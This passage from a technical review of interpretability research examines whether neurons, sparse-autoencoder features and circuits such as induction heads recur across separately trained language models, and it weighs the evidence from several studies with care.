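Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j in the other model, and ρ̄(i, j) is the same quantity after rotation. Each maximum is over all the neurons j in that model. In the following invented example, both neurons have fairly good matches in every model:

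| Other model | Neuron A: best real match | Neuron A: best rotated match | Neuron B: best real match | Neuron B: best rotated match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| d | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so a neuron with a value of 0.60 would qualify but one with 0.25 would not.

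In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has almost the same share as GPT2-medium despite being much closer in size to GPT2-small.

### What universal neurons respond to

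Universal neurons tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, with occasional strong activations. That is what one would expect of neurons that each respond to a single, fairly rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them and sorted them into families with several hundred automatic tests:

- Unigram neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word. They include alphabet neurons, which respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters had at least one.
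- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as negation or plurals.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical writing or places in Canada.

Many of these families were already known from single models. Finding them again by looking for neurons that match across models is evidence that universal neurons are often interpretable. The tests left many neurons unclassified, especially topic neurons, which are hard to label automatically.

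The best match for a neuron was usually at a similar depth in the other model. Neurons that matched well in one copy also tended to match well in the others, so the average does not usually combine one excellent match with three poor ones.

### What the 1–5% means

The figure of 1–5% depends heavily on the cut-off, which is only a convention. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, counted universal neurons in five copies of GPT2-small at three points in training, using three cut-offs:

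| Training steps | Share above 0.6 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five. These percentages are averages over pairs of models, and a neuron counts towards a pair if it passes the cut-off with that one other model. Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged a neuron's scores over four models before applying the cut-off, so a neuron with one excellent match and three poor ones could count for one pair here but fail their test. The two studies also used different amounts of text, so the difference between 5.71% and 4.16% does not show that universality is more common than Gurnee and colleagues found.

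In other respects, the comparison was as favourable to universality as possible, because the copies differed only in their seed. Most neurons still had no close counterpart, which is strong evidence against universality at the level of single neurons. Models with different designs or data would probably share fewer neurons by the same measure.

The 1–5% figure is much weaker evidence against universal features. A feature can recur in every model without having its own neuron in any of them, as the "social security" example suggests. The figure can also overcount features, because many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same model, and several neurons may represent one feature. So 1–5% is not an estimate of the share of features that recur, which could be higher or lower.

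### Universal neurons during training

Most of the universal neurons in Nandan and colleagues' models had appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. At that point, 4.74% of neurons were universal at the 0.5 cut-off, and this share had risen by only about one percentage point by three quarters of the way through. The study does not show when universal neurons first formed, because it had no earlier checkpoints. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers more than 90% were, while neurons in layers 3 to 5 changed more.

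Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. They conclude that universal neurons are especially important, but their description of the control makes this hard to assess. They say they ablated "all non-universal neurons", which would mean removing about 95% of the neurons in the MLP layers. It would be very surprising if that hardly affected the predictions. If they instead removed a smaller sample, they do not give its size or say that they matched it to the universal group.

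Universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing them might do more damage than removing an equal number of other neurons, whether or not other models share them. A fairer test would use control neurons from the same layer with similar weights and activity. The layer matters because ablating universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than ablating them elsewhere. Unigram neurons are concentrated in the first two layers, so part of the effect may come from losing basic information about what the current word is.

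### Neurons with the same effect on predictions

Researchers can also classify neurons by their output weights, which determine how the neurons affect the rest of the model. This lets them find neurons with the same role even if those neurons activate on different inputs.

Gurnee and colleagues found prediction neurons, which make a set of related tokens, such as years, more likely, and suppression neurons, which make such a set less likely. Prediction neurons become more common in the second half of the model, and suppression neurons become much more common in the last layers. This pattern was very similar in all five copies of GPT2-medium and largely held in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Suppression neurons are often active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so they may moderate predictions that are plausible but uncertain.

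Attention-deactivation neurons reduce or shut off the output of attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, by increasing the heads' attention to the first token. A head copies almost nothing from that token, and often directs nearly all its attention there when it has nothing to contribute.

Entropy neurons make a model less confident without changing its preferred answer. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The mechanism depends on the last two operations in the model. LayerNorm rescales the final activations to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix converts them into a score for each token. An entropy neuron works as follows:

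1. It adds a large amount to the activations in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. This favours no particular token.
2. The addition makes the activations larger overall, so LayerNorm divides them by a larger number.
3. The part of the activations that determines the scores shrinks, and the scores move closer together.
4. The probabilities become more even, while the ranking of the tokens stays much the same.

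In a hypothetical example with two possible tokens, scores of 4 and 2 give probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the neuron causes LayerNorm to halve both scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by forcing a neuron's activation to fixed values, which did not show what the neuron does on ordinary text. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of such neurons with their averages and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the test while holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed. The difference between the two results shows how much of the effect depends on LayerNorm.

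Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. This type of neuron therefore recurs across models, but the proposed mechanism explains most of its effect in only some of them. In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron became more active when the text repeated itself. Holding it at its earlier average reduced the model's output entropy by up to 70%, which suggests that the neuron normally limits the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. These neurons move predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token.

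Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by replacing LayerNorm in GPT-2 Medium with a fixed scaling and training the model a little further. Ablating the model's three main entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss, and the model had become overconfident. Further training with LayerNorm left in place also weakened the neurons but did not disable them. The overconfidence was large enough that Baroni and colleagues suspect it had other causes as well.

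*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons. This is evidence of persistence more than of universality, because the post-trained versions start from the base model's weights. The results across model families are more informative because they show that separately trained models develop neurons with a similar role, though not that those neurons activate in the same situations.

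### Larger models and different families

Gurnee and colleagues could not test whether the share of universal neurons falls with model size, because few large models have been trained with several different seeds. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) instead compared models of similar size across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. These models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned activations by position in the underlying text.

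They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's best-correlated counterpart. This rule has no minimum correlation, so it can accept weak matches. The counts are therefore not comparable with the 1–5%, but they can be compared across model sizes. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have about three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall to between a third and a half of its previous value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the growth does not come simply from having more candidates.

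The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, as measured by how strongly their output weights favoured a small set of tokens. The other neurons remained unselective. In larger Pythia models, more of the matched neurons' strongest activations came from computer code and mathematics. All the Pythia models had trained on the same mixture of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code or mathematics.

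Dravid and colleagues explain these trends as competition for a limited number of neurons. In their mathematical model, the most useful features get their own neurons and the rest stay in superposition. A larger network can separate more features, but each additional one is less useful, so the number of separated features grows more slowly than the network. If the usefulness of the r-th feature is proportional to 1/r^β, with β greater than 1, the number of matched neurons grows as the total number of neurons raised to the power 1/β. The observed powers correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. The mathematical model accounts for the shape of the trend, but it assumes that separately trained networks share the same ranking of features, which is itself a form of universality.

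Dravid and colleagues took a neuron from Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and had a match in OPT, and used its activation to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript. They compared only one neuron of each kind, so the test doesn't show how typical this difference in specificity is.

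## Learned features and circuits across training runs, sizes and architectures

Comparing single neurons misses features in superposition, so researchers often extract features from each model's activations first, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and compare those instead. Models match much more closely on these features than on their neurons. But SAEs are trained networks too, and two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features, so it is often unclear whether a mismatch comes from the models or the SAEs.

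### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activations have dimensions, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of these directions. For a list of activations h, it computes:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder, E and b, turns h into a list z with one number per dictionary entry. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves the rest positive. The SAE multiplies each direction in the decoder D by its number in z and adds the results to a constant c to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping z sparse. ReLU SAEs keep z sparse by penalizing its sum, whereas TopK SAEs keep only the k largest numbers. Below, an "SAE feature" means one dictionary entry, with its direction in D and its activation in z.

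In the following invented example, two models each store three features in two neurons. Only one feature is active at a time, with strength 2. The models use the same arrangement of directions, but model B's is rotated by 45°.

| Active feature | Model A's neurons | Model B's neurons | SAE features in either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.00, 0.00 | 1.41, 1.41 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Code | −1.00, 1.73 | −1.93, 0.52 | 0, 2, 0 |
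| Medicine | −1.00, −1.73 | 0.52, −1.93 | 0, 0, 2 |

If the three inputs are equally common, no neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in B. The SAE features match perfectly, provided each SAE finds the right three directions.

Real SAEs may not find these features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

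### Matching features one by one

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) was an early comparison of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features between models, using two one-layer toy language models. It found features in the two models that responded to the same concepts, according to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr et al., 2024).

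Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, applied the idea to two different architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries a running state that it updates at every token. Both models had trained on the same dataset and divide text into tokens in the same way. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model and ran a million tokens of text through both. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba. They then repeated the search with closer relatives of the original model:

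| Pythia's SAE features compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below 0.2 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowers the mean from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. More than half of the apparent mismatch between Pythia and Mamba would therefore appear even if the model stayed the same. The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.044 because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gives each Pythia feature more candidates to match.

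When Wang and colleagues compared the two models' neurons instead, the mean was only 0.291. This is unsurprising, since only 1–5% of neurons are universal even between copies of the same model.

The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as single words, prefixes and punctuation marks. Both models receive the same tokens, so these matches are weak evidence about what the models compute. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matched pairs often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. A middling correlation can therefore mean that the features differ or that the two models represent the same feature with different strengths. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

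### Comparing whole feature spaces

Two models may have matching features but arrange them differently. For example, both might have a feature for each month, but only one might place the months in a circle. Lan and colleagues tested whether the arrangement recurs. They paired each SAE feature in one model with its best-correlated counterpart in another, then compared the directions of the paired features using SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA measures how well the two sets of directions line up after the best linear transformation of each. RSA measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

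The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, against 0.009 when the researchers paired features at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. The two feature spaces can be aligned fairly well, but the distances between features correspond only loosely. Some groups of related features scored higher. Emotion features in two Pythia models reached 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs, although there were only 24 of them.

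These scores come from a favourable selection of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Only about 10–30% of pairs remained. The models were also closely related, such as two sizes of Gemma or two versions of Llama 3.

Individual features can match well across models even when their feature spaces differ. In some layers, matched features had an average correlation of about 0.6, but the similarity of their spaces, measured by SVCCA, was only 0.03.

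### One dictionary for several models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four models instead of matching features after training. The models, Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, come from different families and have about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a dictionary entry has a different direction in each model but is meant to represent the same feature in all of them. During training, each model's feature activations had to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

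SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model. Its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as features from separate SAEs that were matched after training. When the 128 most active features for a piece of text were selected separately for each model, about 59 were the same in all four.

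Because training rewarded this agreement, the correlations do not show that the models would arrive at the same features independently. A better test is whether the dictionary works for models that were not used to create it. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each added model. Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated lab, did as well with the shared dictionary as with its own SAE. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention with a simpler variant in most of its layers, reached 97%. Even in this test, the new encoder learned to follow the original models' selection of features. The results show that one list of features can describe quite different models with little loss, but other lists might do so equally well.

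### Different seeds find different features

The main objection to all these comparisons comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then matched the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (identical directions score 1).

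Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of those the model "truly" uses.

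The share of features that recur across seeds depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and less with larger dictionaries or more active features. They also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues, who used ReLU SAEs, saw fairly good agreement between seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), about 64% of the features in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M recurred across all three seeds when k was 64, but only 3.4% did when k was 256. Many features in the k = 256 SAEs never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% recurred.

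A good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The SAE trained on 50 million tokens already reconstructed almost as well as the reference.

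Seed dependence makes negative results especially hard to interpret. Suppose researchers find a feature for court citations in one model's SAE but find no match in a second model's SAE. The second model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have divided the same activations differently. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by training several SAEs on each model. If the feature appears in every SAE for the first model and in none for the second, the models probably differ.

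Positive results are harder to dismiss, because a match has to appear despite the randomness in training two SAEs. But a match shows only that both models' activations can be divided in a certain way, and other seeds might have produced a different set of shared features. Features that are easy to describe may also fail to recur. In a test on a GPT-2 model with random weights, SAE features could still get high scores for their automatically written descriptions, but few of them recurred across seeds.

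### Stable subspaces

That test comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who also reply to the objection in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their activating less often.

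Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different SAEs lie in much the same subspace. They suggest that the SAEs capture the same part of the activations but represent it with different directions. They tested this on artificial data with 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding many features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but instability in real models may also have other causes.

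In GPT-2, the evidence for shared subspaces is weaker than the name suggests. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size also captures 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so some overlap would occur by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE and then recognised them almost equally well in another.

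Lim and colleagues found that features were more likely to recur when their nearest neighbours in the same SAE were more similar to them. They had expected features in these crowded parts of the dictionary to be less stable, since an SAE would have many similar directions to choose from. Each stable feature and its match responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the second-best match was almost zero. A stable feature therefore seems to be the same feature each time, rather than a match to any nearby direction. The test did not cover unstable features, so the subspace explanation for them remains possible. All the SAEs also saw their training data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

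If subspaces are more reproducible than individual features, comparing whole feature spaces should be more reliable than matching features one by one. The method of Lan and colleagues gains only part of this advantage because it starts by pairing individual features. Another option is to compare only features that recur across several SAEs for the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features, and after some further training these reconstructed GPT-2's activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs.

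### Induction heads

Most of the evidence for shared features is correlational. Two models can represent the same feature but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how each shared feature affected the models' outputs, and the scores for the same feature in different models had a correlation of only 0.48. To show that two models share a circuit, researchers have to intervene on both networks and check that corresponding parts have corresponding effects.

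The standard example of a recurring circuit is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. In a transformer, it combines two attention heads:

1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head looks for a token that followed "Ada" earlier, finds "Lovelace" and raises its score.

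Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, reviews the evidence that induction heads recur across models. Earlier studies found them at similar relative depths in transformers of many sizes, and saw them develop in similar ways during training. In each case, they work with a previous-token head. Trott suggests that induction heads recur so widely because copying earlier sequences directly improves next-token prediction.

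In his own experiment, Trott measured attention to the previous token, which the first step of the circuit requires. He examined Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. In all of them, heads that attend mainly to the previous token developed after about 1,000 training steps, slightly earlier in the larger models. Their location was less consistent; in the smallest model, the strongest such head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott observed where heads attend but did not test what they contribute to predictions. The models also share their training data, so the timing may differ in models trained on other data.

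Wang and colleagues studied how Mamba performs induction without attention heads. They ran the model on a text and on an altered version, replaced the activations along one path with those from the altered version, and measured how far the score of the expected token fell. The running state in layer 17 had the largest effect. When a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an operation in that layer that mixes each token with the few before it combines the first "Ada" with "Lovelace". The result enters the state one token after "Lovelace", and the model retrieves it at the second "Ada" to predict "Lovelace".

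The transformer stores this information at "Lovelace" itself. Mamba could do so too, but it stores it at the next token, and Wang and colleagues do not know why. They conclude that the two architectures use the same algorithm with a small difference in implementation. They judged this by comparing diagrams of the two circuits and did not measure the similarity.

### Other circuits

Induction is a simple task with an obvious solution, so its circuits may be unusually likely to recur across models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) uses interventions to locate the circuits with which transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compute which of two numbers is larger. In the Qwen family, models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads supplied the information needed for the answer. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was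 spread over many components. Models from the same family tend to have similar designs and training data, which could explain the similarity within Qwen. The differences between families show that models can perform the same simple task well with different circuits.

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues report much more sharing between vision models in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026). They trained a common dictionary across the layers of two large image classifiers, then reduced each model's circuit for recognising a class, such as rabbits, to the features that mattered. A few hundred features used by both circuits were enough for 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit, so the models weighted some shared concepts differently.

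As with SharedSAE, training the dictionary on both models at once favours shared features. But Thasarathan and colleagues also used the shared circuits to transfer a class from one model to the other without training the second model further. The transfer is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the second model can use the shared features in its own computation, although it does not show that the model would have learned the same circuit by itself.
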